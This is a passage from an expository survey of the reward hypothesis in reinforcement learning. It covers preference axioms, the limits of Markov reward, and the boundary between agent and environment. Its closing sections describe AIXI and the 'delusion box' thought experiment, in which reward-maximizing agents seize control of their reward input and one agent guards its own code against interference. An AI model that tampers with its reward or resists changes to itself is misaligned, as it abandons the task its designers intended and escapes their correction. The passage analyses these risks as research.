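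Additivity implies that one can optimize each part of a history separately and ignore the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to their fifth axiom with every discount equal to 1. Path-obliviousness means that only the starting point and the result matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say that this suits chess and tennis but not figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance.

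Bowling and colleagues also claim that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom if discounts can take any value from 0 upwards. This is not quite right, because a discount of 0 makes everything after the step equally good, which memorylessness does not allow. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman later amended memorylessness to allow this.

Discounts that depend on the transition were already in use for practical reasons. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) introduced them so that a task could be described separately from its environment. One of its examples has three states in a row. Every move gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent moves right from the third state, which takes it back to the first. A discount of 0 on that move alone expresses this. If the discount were 0 on every arrival in the first state, an agent in the second state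 could end the episode by stepping back, for a total reward of −1 instead of the −2 it would get by moving right twice.

Discounts between 0 and 1 can also help. White simulated a taxi that had to collect a passenger, with extra penalties for turning that doubled once the passenger was on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi took the route to the passenger with the smallest penalty but had to make more turns afterwards, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1, it approached from a better direction and the total was −7.7.

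Pitis showed that a constant discount can fail to represent preferences that look reasonable. In the example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, and it can also jump down from a higher path to a lower one. Pitis assigns the three paths utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and also assigns utilities to some of the routes that include a jump. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the other routes give the path with utility 100 a value of −30 and the path with utility 0 a value of −20, which reverses their order. The reversal occurs with every constant discount below 1.

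A constant discount is still enough if only the best policy matters. Pitis proves that for any discount below 1, there is a reward function that makes the same policy optimal, with the same values. But this reward function may rank the inferior policies wrongly, which matters because, as Pitis notes, an agent may never find the best one. The designer would also need to know the utility of acting optimally from every state, and so would have to solve the problem before specifying the reward.

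Pitis also disagrees with Bowling and colleagues about whether γ can exceed 1. Suppose a glass of wine makes whatever the owner eats next twice as enjoyable. This goal satisfies memorylessness, with a multiplier of 2, but Bowling and colleagues' axiom rules it out. The economists Meyer and Epstein had argued for the limit of 1 by imagining the same step repeated over and over, which would make later utilities grow without bound if the multiplier were above 1. Pitis replies that such a sequence may be impossible, like a chess game in which White plays e4 on every move, and that preferences need not cover impossible sequences. Pitis therefore allows multipliers above 1 as long as the weight given to the distant future still shrinks in the long run.

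If discounts vary, the agent receives either two numbers per step or one number that depends on the past. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that memoryless goals may need a second signal, the multiplier, in addition to the reward. Bowling and colleagues treat the discount as part of how rewards are summed, and suggest that a designer who supplies the signal apply the discounts before sending it. The kitchen robot would then receive 2 for the apple and 0.5 for the banana after it, and add them up. These are the same numbers as the instalments, but the designer has to remember only the product of the discounts so far, instead of the whole history.

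### What the theorem settles

Bowling and colleagues specify what must be true of goals for the reward hypothesis to hold, and say that they neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis itself. People can therefore accept the theorem and still disagree about the hypothesis. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) call the hypothesis "axiomatically settled" and do not contest it on its own terms, but they argue that the goals of living things violate completeness and independence.

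For a designer, the theorem is mainly a warning. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan write that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey the five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. If a designer enters 2 for an apple, 1 for a banana and a discount of 0.5 after an apple, then a second apple adds 1, which the designer may not have considered. Such consequences are hard to spot from the axioms. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes itself as a study of what these systems of axioms mean in practice with a fixed discount.

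The theorem also assumes that a goal is a preference between lotteries over histories. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work by Abel and others, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. The policies produce identical histories, so under the assumptions they must be equally good, even though someone might want to call only one of them acceptable.

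Suppose the owner wants a robot that would never serve a mouldy apple. In a house where all the fruit is fresh, a careful robot and a careless one behave identically, so no reward for what happens there can rank the careful one higher. A defender of the assumptions can answer that the goal covers other houses too, and that the same reward would favour the careful robot wherever there is mould. This is a good answer if the owner cares about what gets served, but it does not help if the owner wants the robot to have a careful character even where this never affects what it does.

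Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan describe preferences as "just another language" for goals. Programs and logical formulas can also express goals. Abel and Ho develop the idea by comparing goals with sentences. In their comparison, a reward is like a sentence's wording and a preference between policies is like its meaning, so different rewards can express the same preference. They expect other ways of connecting the two to be worth exploring, and they leave open which axioms to choose for goals.

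### The objection that people are irrational

Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists have shown that people's choices often break the rules of rational choice. For instance, a person may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 when the hundredth day comes. Under memorylessness, delaying both options by the same hundred days should not change the preference. One might conclude that the axioms do not describe human goals, and so the hypothesis is false for those goals.

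Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. If someone wants to save money but spends it, that does not show the goal was incoherent. Pitis makes a similar point about discounting, arguing that minds with limited capacity are bound to violate the rules of rationality and that we cannot infer from this what the rules should be.

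The reply works well for mistakes and weakness of will, where the person would agree that something went wrong. It is less convincing if the person stands by both the choice made in advance and the one made on the day, because it is then unclear which expresses the goal. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result presumes that all goals can be rationally expressed. Sutton's sentence covers everything we mean by goals, so a defender would have to add that inconsistent aims are not really goals. A designer can often avoid the problem by revising the preferences until they are consistent before writing the reward, but a psychologist who wants to describe the goals people actually have cannot.

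## Goals that a Markov reward cannot express

The kitchen owner has no use for a second apple, and no Markov reward can express this unless the state records what the owner has eaten. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which other goals a Markov reward cannot express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and sends rewards to an agent, Bob. The environment and its states are fixed, so Alice can choose only the rewards.

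Alice's task can take three forms: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. Abel and colleagues wanted more than an instruction such as "reach the goal as fast as possible", because that does not specify whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every acceptable policy has the highest possible value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. A looser version allows the acceptable policies to differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

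Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three forms of task, there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho restate this as a result about every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, for example, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

### Acting differently in two states

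The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, where the task is to act differently in the two states. Let V(12) be the value of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Suppose that actions do not affect the next state. Every policy then visits each state equally often, so its value is the sum of a part x from the first state and a part y from the second:

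V(12) + V(21) = x(1) + y(2) + x(2) + y(1) = V(11) + V(22)

If V(12) and V(21) both exceeded V(11) and V(22), the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount or the effects of the actions does not help. In a similar task, which they call "always move the same direction", a robot on a grid may choose any direction but has to keep to it.

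Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to a violation of their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, an earlier step can shrink a preference about what follows but cannot reverse it. The goal violates the axiom because action 2 is better in the second state if the agent took action 1 in the first, but worse if it took action 2. If the state also records the earlier action, a reward of 1 for choosing a different action becomes Markov.

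Some sets can be expressed only under the looser version of the definition. Suppose that only the policy 22 is unacceptable. Because the sums are equal, no reward can make the other three policies equally good without making 22 just as good. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 makes 22 worse than all three.

### How many tasks have a reward

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. The requirement that one policy be better than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming finds the rewards that separate acceptable from unacceptable policies by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

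Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them only with unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. If the first policy is unacceptable, the sequence must include one of the compared policies before it reaches an acceptable one. Every acceptable policy has a higher value than the compared policies, so it also has a higher value than the first policy.

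The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task description. However, a complete ranking can be enormous, since 20 states and three actions allow about 3.5 billion policies that always take the same action in the same state. The polynomial growth also requires that rewards can take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward expresses a given ranking is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

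Abel and colleagues tested how often a Markov reward can express a task by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. In nearly all settings, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the sets grew and as their policies differed more from one another.

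The share of policy sets that a Markov reward can make optimal, with no other policy also optimal, can fall sharply as the sets get larger. For example, four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. If the agent visits every state whatever it does, a reward can make any one of them the only optimal policy. It can make two or three policies the only optimal ones only if they differ from one another in a single state, because otherwise another policy that combined their actions would also be optimal. Of the 3,240 pairs, 324 meet this condition, or 10%. Of the 85,320 sets of three, 108 do, or about one in 790.

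These shares describe arbitrary sets, but people's goals are not arbitrary. For example, someone who accepts two ways of cleaning an office usually also accepts many combinations of them. The experiment therefore shows that inexpressible tasks are not rare among all possible tasks, but not what share of human goals are inexpressible.

A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the agent should take action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so the designer has to reward being in A. In the second environment the actions have the opposite effects, so the designer has to reward being in B. No single reward for states works in both. This particular conflict disappears if the designer can reward the prescribed actions directly,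 though that again requires knowing the right behaviour in advance.

### Goals about what never happens

Abel and colleagues' other main example, mentioned earlier, has two policies that differ only in a state that neither reaches. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second, but a policy that takes action 2 in both earns exactly as much. Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state type of counterexample. It breaks their assumption that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories, but it breaks none of the five axioms.

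*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* identifies a more practical group of goals, called modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do, even if it never does it. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. A robot that stays close to an open door obeys this instruction even if it never goes back, but it would violate the instruction if it made the same movements after someone had locked the door.

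A designer who knows the building can work out in advance which rooms the robot can return from, and penalize entering the others. This works well for one building, but the reward then depends on the building's layout and stops expressing the goal when someone bricks up a corridor. The instruction would still apply, because it refers to whatever is possible in the robot's surroundings.

### Risk

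Bowling and colleagues illustrate the problem of risk with a game in two steps. A coin first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then picks a further reward of 0 or 1. Suppose that the score of a policy is its average total minus four times the variance of the total:

| Second choice | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
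| always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| same as the coin | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy has to remember the coin, because an agent without memory cannot score more than 0.5, even if it chooses at random. But every Markov reward has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state, so no Markov reward can express this goal if the state does not record the coin.

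Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and propose adding the missing information to the state. A reward of 1 for picking the opposite of the coin then makes the right policy optimal. This solves the game but not the general problem, because a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. Under such a penalty, a guaranteed 1 scores 1 and is better than a guaranteed 0, which scores 0. But if each is replaced with a 0 half the time, the guaranteed 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores −0.5 and is worse than the guaranteed 0, which is unchanged. A defender of the reward hypothesis can fairly call this goal a mistake, since it prefers a certain 0 to a gamble that can only do as well or better.

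A designer can make an agent cautious in a more sensible way by applying a utility function with diminishing gains, such as the square root, to the total reward. The agent then prefers a guaranteed 10 (utility 3.16) to an even chance of 21 or nothing (expected utility 2.29). These preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and break only the fifth, because the value of the next unit of reward depends on how much the agent already has.

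Independence rules out some attitudes to risk, but not risk aversion in general. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its money is risk-averse and satisfies independence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan write that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals because of the Allais paradox, which concerns a more specific pattern of preferences. In a common version, people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million.

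### Limits and competing objectives

In a constrained task, the agent has to maximize one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show with four histories, each made of two steps to the left (L) or right (R), that such a goal can break both independence and continuity. The following payoffs, chosen for illustration, fit their argument:

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
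|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −1 |
| LR | 1 | −1 |
| RL | 2 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the second reward must average at least 0. An even chance of RL or RR averages 1 on the main reward and 0 on the second, so it is allowed. LL is not allowed, so the gamble is better than LL. If each is mixed equally with RR, the gamble's mixture averages 0.5 on both rewards, while LL's averages 2 on the main reward and 0 on the second. Both mixtures are allowed, and LL's is now better because its main reward is higher. This reversal violates independence.

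An even chance of LR or RR gives averages of 0.5 and 0. This gamble is allowed, so it ranks between the first gamble and LL. Continuity then requires some mixture of the first gamble and LL to be exactly as good as this one. No such mixture exists, because even a tiny chance of LL pushes the second average below 0.

Engineers often respond by penalizing violations. If the second reward counts double, LL and RR both total 2, and the other two histories total less. The best allowed behaviour, an even mixture of LL and RR, is then optimal, but so is choosing LL every time, which breaks the limit. A penalty works well when the limit stands for a harm that the designer could state directly, but it is inadequate when the limit itself is part of the goal.

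Bowling and colleagues also consider an autonomous taxi that runs between an airport and a university and must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those rewards. The result extends a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining individuals' preferences into a group's.

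Suppose the designer judges the taxi by its lowest average score. A cautious policy averages 4 for safety and 0 for timeliness, and a hasty one averages 0 and 4. If the taxi tosses a coin at the start to choose between them, it averages 2 on both, so the designer prefers the coin toss to either policy. No weighted sum can express this preference, because it gives the coin toss the average of the two policies' totals, which cannot exceed both. This goal also violates independence.

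The taxi's owner may reply that everyone who runs a taxi already trades safety against time, if only by choosing a speed. This is a persuasive argument for using weighted sums to settle conflicts in many practical decisions, but it does not show that every goal with several parts is a weighted sum.

More numbers can express more tasks. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the agent several rewards and a minimum return for each. For the task of acting differently in two states, action 1 earns (0, 0), action 2 earns (1, −1), and the minimums are 2 and −8. If the states alternate and γ is 0.9, the results are:

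| Policy | Returns | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 and 0 | no |
| 12 | 4.74 and −4.74 | yes |
| 21 | 5.26 and −5.26 | yes |
| 22 | 10 and −10 | no |

Miura proves that this method works for any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy takes the same actions in the same states equally often as an unacceptable one. That condition excludes the steady-state example. The method never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. But an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between 11 and 22 averages 5 and −5, so it meets both minimums even though both policies are unacceptable.

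### Strict priorities

A designer may want the taxi to put safety before everything else and consider punctuality only when two policies are equally safe. Such a goal is called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. It violates the continuity axiom but can satisfy the others. Shakerinava and colleagues describe the case where any chance of one unacceptable outcome, such as a crash, is worse than any other outcome. Two numbers are then enough to rank policies: the probability of avoiding the unacceptable outcome, and the expected utility if the agent avoids it.

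These goals are easier to handle than limits on averages. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, there is a policy that is optimal from every starting state, uses only the current state, and never chooses actions at random. With a limit on an average, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

A large penalty can often replace the second number. Suppose that any two policies that are not equally safe differ by at least 0.001 in their probability of a crash, and that no two policies differ by more than 10 in everything else. A penalty of more than 10,000 per crash then ranks the policies as strict priority would. The designer has to know the smallest difference in risk to set this penalty, and there is no smallest difference if the agent can mix policies at random in any proportion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge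 that simpler rewards may be enough in a known environment, and that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon. If every trip carries some risk, a taxi that gives strict priority to avoiding crashes would never make a trip.

### Values that people cannot compare

The completeness axiom requires a judgement about every pair of outcomes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan challenge this with the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Likewise, someone may be unable to say whether a walk on the beach is better than breakfast without knowing what the comparison is for.

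A person who cannot choose between a walk and a breakfast need not consider them equally good. Philosophers often test this by slightly improving one option. If the person considered the two exactly equal, they would prefer a slightly better breakfast to the walk. If they still cannot choose, they did not consider the original options equal, and assigning a single number to each option cannot represent their view.

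An agent has to act even when the person hasn't ranked its options, so a designer could complete the ranking by giving each value a positive weight. Any such weighting ranks an option higher when it is better in every way, and it also ranks the options that are better in some ways and worse in others. This produces a usable agent, but the reward then contains trade-offs that the person never accepted.

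Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead treat an expert's inability to choose between two trajectories as information. The expert may answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Existing methods often discard pairs that the expert cannot rank, but Drago and colleagues use them to learn a separate reward for each objective, such as speed and safety. If one car trip is faster and the other is safer, the answer "incomparable" shows where the objectives conflict.

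Having two or more objectives makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, in this case, no model that treats the four answers sensibly gives a convex learning problem, so a search that accepts only improvements in fit may stop at a solution that is not the best. The method also assumes that the designer knows the number of objectives. There is usually no single best policy, so someone still has to choose from a set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another.

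### What a richer state can repair

Goals that break only the fifth axiom, such as acting differently in two states or applying a square root to the total, become expressible if the state records enough of the past or the reward may depend on the whole history. A general defence of the reward hypothesis is that all these failures come from a poor choice of state, but this doesn't hold for limits on averages, strict priorities that allow mixtures, or incomparable values. Those goals break at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and the expected sum of any single reward satisfies all four, however much history the reward takes into account.

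Where the defence works, how practical it is depends on how much the agent has to remember. After 100 coin tosses that each give a reward of 0 or 1, there are about 10^30 possible histories but only 101 possible totals, so a running total is far more manageable than a full history. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards which depend on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of cases grows so quickly.

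Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add such a total, which they call stock, to the state. With discounting, they update it as follows:

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. Their method also predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average, so it can pursue goals such as keeping the return close to a target or improving the average of the worst outcomes. In tasks with a fixed end and no discounting, it can maximize the expected value of any utility function of the return. They also trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and finish with different scores, which they chose by setting its initial stock.

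Ávila Pires and colleagues state the method's limits as conditions on the goal. First, a plan that is at least as good as another in every situation must still be at least as good when chance decides which situation arises. A variance penalty fails this condition. In the coin game, an agent that has already received a 1 compares a certain total of 2 with a certain total of 1. Neither has any variance, so it picks 1 again, for a total of 2. It also picks 1 after a 0, and its policy scores 0.5 instead of the 1 it could have had. The agent remembers the coin, but the plan that looked best before the toss no longer looks best afterwards. Second, when discounting applies, the ranking of plans must stay the same if every return is multiplied by γ. For tasks without an end, the proof also requires that small changes in the return never cause a jump in the score.

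Enlarging the state also moves part of the goal into the description of the environment. In the coin game, the designer can write a simple reward only after adding the coin to the state. Someone who accepts this change can keep Sutton's hypothesis, but can no longer specify a new goal by replacing the reward function alone.

Recent work treats Markov reward as one of several ways to express goals. In their 2026 comparison, Abel and Ho list strict priorities, limits on averages and risk-sensitive goals among those that go beyond it. They also include a 2025 proposal by Davidson and colleagues to represent goals as reward-producing programs, which can keep counts and combine simpler goals. Such a program could give the kitchen robot a reward of 2 for the first apple of the day and 0 for the next. Abel and Ho consider the proposal consistent with Sutton's hypothesis because the program still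 outputs a number, although that number may depend on much more than the latest step. They say the field arguably chose its standard way of adding up rewards because it makes values easy to compute.

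## Why the textbook places reward outside the agent

The sensor that counts cans and the program that turns the count into a reward may both be inside the can-collecting robot's casing. Sutton and Barto would still treat them as part of the environment, because their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it.

This rule makes the agent much smaller than the machine or animal that contains it. A robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The agent can send a voltage to a motor, but it cannot decide how the motor responds. Sutton and Barto even assign the system that turns raw sensor readings into a state to the environment, at least nominally. The agent is only the part that picks actions and learns from the results.

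Where the boundary between agent and environment lies depends on the task. In one of the textbook's exercises, a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, the turning forces on the tires, or choices of where to go, and each option puts a different amount of the world inside the agent. A complicated robot may also contain several agents, in which case a high-level agent's decisions are part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

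Sutton and Barto apply the rule to reward because the reward computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. If the can-collecting robot could enter its own reward at each step, up to the 3 it gets for its best searches, it would enter 3 every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return would be 30, compared with 13.79 for the best policy in the original task. But it would get 30 whether it searched, waited or ran its battery flat, so the reward would no longer favour any particular behaviour in the office.

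Stored values, unlike the reward, are inside the agent, and the learning algorithm changes them all the time. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes a critic in the environment, which supplies the reward, from an adaptive critic inside the agent, which learns to predict the return. A rise in the adaptive critic's prediction can reinforce an action before any reward arrives.

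Sutton and Barto write that the boundary between agent and environment marks the "limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". An agent may know exactly how its rewards depend on its actions and still find the task difficult, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. The robot could store the whole rule that collecting a can gives a reward of 1 and needing a rescue gives −3, but it couldn't decide to change the reward for a rescue to 5.

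### Three meanings of "external"

An external reward might be one that comes from outside the body, one that is outside the agent's control, or one that somebody else supplies. People easily run these meanings together, because all three apply when an office manager types in a score for the robot. In other cases they come apart:

| How the reward arises | Outside the body | Outside the agent's control | Supplied by someone else |
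|---|---|---|---|
| An office manager types in a score | yes | yes | yes |
| A program on another computer scores a game | yes | yes | no |
| A sensor in the robot's bin registers a can | no | yes | no |
| The taste of sugar triggers a signal in an animal's brain | no | yes | no |
| A person awards themselves points whenever they like | no | no | no |

Sutton and Barto place reward outside the agent only in the sense that the agent doesn't control it. They presume that animals and machines compute rewards inside their own bodies. A memory, an idea or a hallucination can trigger a reward signal in the brain, even though nothing in the outside world corresponds to it. Sutton and Barto also doubt that a brain contains one master reward signal, and regard the single reward number in their equations as a summary of many neural signals.

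The last column of the table shows who supplies each individual reward. An engineer usually writes the rule, but it may then produce rewards without anyone having to judge anything. *The Reward Problem* (2024) mentions the Tromp-Taylor rules of Go, which give a computable score for any game and which DeepMind used to train its program AlphaGo. In animals, evolution built the machinery that produces rewards, so no person was involved even at the start. The same paper points out that researchers were already asking in 2009 whether reward functions are intrinsic or extrinsic to the agent.

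### A critic inside the organism

The textbook's standard diagram has one box for the agent and one for the environment, which makes it easy to picture an animal in its surroundings. Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, redrew it with the environment divided in two. The external environment is the world outside the organism, and it sends sensations to an internal environment, which contains the critic. The internal environment sends states and rewards to the agent, receives its decisions, and turns them into actions on the outside world. The internal environment and the agent make up the organism.

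The agent in this diagram is the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. Its decisions need not be movements, and Barto gives the release of a hormone as an example. When the organism senses a pat on the head, the critic produces a reward. The reward can also depend on the condition of the body, since water is more rewarding to a thirsty animal. Barto therefore divides the state into internal and external components, and the reward function can use both.

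This arrangement can resolve the paradox of reward that Haas discusses, because one part of the animal produces the reward and another part receives it without being able to change it at will.

Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, stress that the new diagram adds detail to the standard one without changing it. They conclude that all reward is intrinsic if "intrinsic" means produced within the organism. They therefore call a reward extrinsic if it comes from a function written for one problem, such as winning at backgammon, and intrinsic if it comes from a function meant to help with a wide range of problems.

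Singh and colleagues tested such a function in a simulated playroom. The agent controlled an eye, a hand and a marker, and the room contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The designers decided that changes in light and sound were interesting, and the critic rewarded such a change according to how unexpected it was:

intrinsic reward = τ × (1 − predicted probability of the event)

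Here τ is a constant that sets the size of the reward. If τ is 1 and the agent predicts a 10% chance that the light will come on, the agent earns 0.9 when it does. With practice the prediction may rise to 90%, and the agent then earns only 0.1 for the same event. The agent learned to switch on the light, then moved on to harder things as the reward shrank. Making the monkey cry out took 14 steps, and an agent with these intrinsic rewards learned to do it much faster than one rewarded only for the cry.

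The reward in this experiment depends on what the agent has learned, because the predicted probability comes from a model that the agent builds. The same event in the same room can produce a reward of 0.9 or 0.1 depending on what the agent knows. This does not break the boundary rule, because the agent cannot set the prediction at will and can change it only by gathering experience. Barto also places an organism's memories, beliefs and knowledge in the internal environment.

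*Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post, argues that surprise is a poor account of human curiosity. The night sky is among the most predictable things people see, yet scientists have studied it for millennia because they wanted to explain it. A critic that rewarded explanation would have to assess the agent's understanding, which would tie the reward even more closely to knowledge.

### Goldberg's objection

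The post also credits a more basic objection to Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, and Hadi Vafaii, who hold that reward belongs in the agent. In their view, the world only changes from one state to another, and the agent has to observe the change and work out how rewarding it is. The post compares this with colour. Photons exist outside the brain, but the brain constructs colour from the signals it receives.

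Whether this conflicts with the textbook depends on what "agent" means. If the agent is the whole organism, Barto and his colleagues agree that it produces its own rewards. If the agent is only the part that learns and decides, the comparison with colour supports the textbook. A person cannot decide to see a red apple as blue, so by the boundary rule colour vision is part of the environment too. A completely intrinsic reward would break a fundamental assumption of reinforcement learning, as the post claims, only if the environment had to be outside the body.

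Sutton and Barto themselves offer a description close to Goldberg's. In their last chapter they consider an environment that sends only observations, so that the record of a run contains no explicit rewards:

A0, O1, A1, O2, A2, O3, ...

The reward is then a known function of the observation. They say this assumption loses no generality, because the observation can be a list of numbers that includes the reward. The office manager's evening score would have to arrive as part of the observation.

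A defender of the standard diagram can reply that the algorithms are the same whether the reward comes from outside the agent or the agent computes it. Suppose the robot's stored value for an action is 10, the next state's value is 12, γ is 0.9, and each update moves the stored value a tenth of the way to its target. A reward of 1 makes the target 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the new value is 10.18 in either case.

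This reply is correct about the update. However, an agent that has the reward function, and not just its outputs, can also score events that have not happened and rescore old experience when the goal changes. The two descriptions are therefore equivalent only if they give the agent the same information. The textbook allows an agent to know its reward function, but the book's diagram includes only the number.

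Goldberg's answer to the reply is that notation shapes thought. Barto's chapter provides some evidence for this by reporting a common belief that reinforcement learning can deal only with extrinsic motivation, because the agent has a separate input for reward. Nothing in the mathematics implies this, so the belief probably comes partly from the way people draw and describe the problem. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticize a broader habit of modelling environments rather than agents, which they call the environment spotlight. With the reward on the environment's side, a researcher can specify a complete task without saying anything about the agent. But Singh and colleagues studied intrinsic reward within the standard framework, so the notation did not prevent them from thinking of it.

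### AIXI and the delusion box

The boundary rule allows an agent to influence its reward through the world, as the robot does when it finds a can. An agent that could act on the equipment that computes its reward would also be doing this. The equipment would still count as part of the environment, but the reward would no longer define the task the designer had in mind. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that agents can discover unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways to make their environments deliver reward. Their statement that the reward computation must be beyond the agent's arbitrary control is therefore a requirement that the designer cannot meet just by drawing the boundary in the right place.

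Suppose the robot could also fix its reward at 3 per step, whatever happened in the office. Even if it first had to go seven steps without reward, this option would be worth 0.9⁷ × 30, or about 14.35. That is more than the 13.79 it can get by collecting cans, so the policy with the highest return would take it.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is a useful case because it has no limits on computation, though no real computer could carry out its calculations. Ring and Orseau describe how it works in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. At each step, AIXI receives a percept consisting of a reward between 0 and 1 and other information about the environment. It considers every computer program that would have produced all its percepts so far, given its actions. A program n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. AIXI then chooses the action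 with the highest expected total reward over a set number of future steps.

AIXI starts without a reward function. It learns what leads to reward in the same way it learns what leads to any other part of a percept, using the same programs to predict both. Its goal is to make one part of the percept, the reward, as high as possible. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), in an entry on the forum LessWrong, recounts an early argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

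Ring and Orseau examined this possibility with a thought experiment in which everything the environment sends to the agent first passes through a delusion box. The box initially leaves the agent's percepts unchanged, but the agent can program it to alter them. A reward-maximizing agent would program the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step if it were confident enough that the box existed.

They also calculate how confident it has to be. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

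P > 1 / (2 − r)

The threshold is 2/3 if r is 0.5 and about 0.91 if r is 0.9. An agent that already gets high rewards may need stronger evidence, because it has less to gain.

Ring and Orseau apply the same test to three agents that do not receive a reward:

| Agent | What it tries to achieve | Keeps using the box |
|---|---|---|
| reward-maximizing | high rewards | yes |
| goal-seeking | certain observations, as soon as possible | yes |
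| prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next input | yes |
| knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as possible | no |

The goal-seeking agent already has its goal inside it, as Goldberg would prefer, but it still uses the box because its goal refers only to what it observes. Moving the reward function into the agent therefore does not solve the problem by itself. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because inputs it generated itself would teach it nothing about the world.

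Ring and Orseau make clear that these arguments are informal. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists and, at first, that nothing can harm the agent. When Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code, they find in a simplified case that the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. It still monitors the world, but only for threats that could stop it from using the box.

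### Whether advanced agents would intervene in their reward

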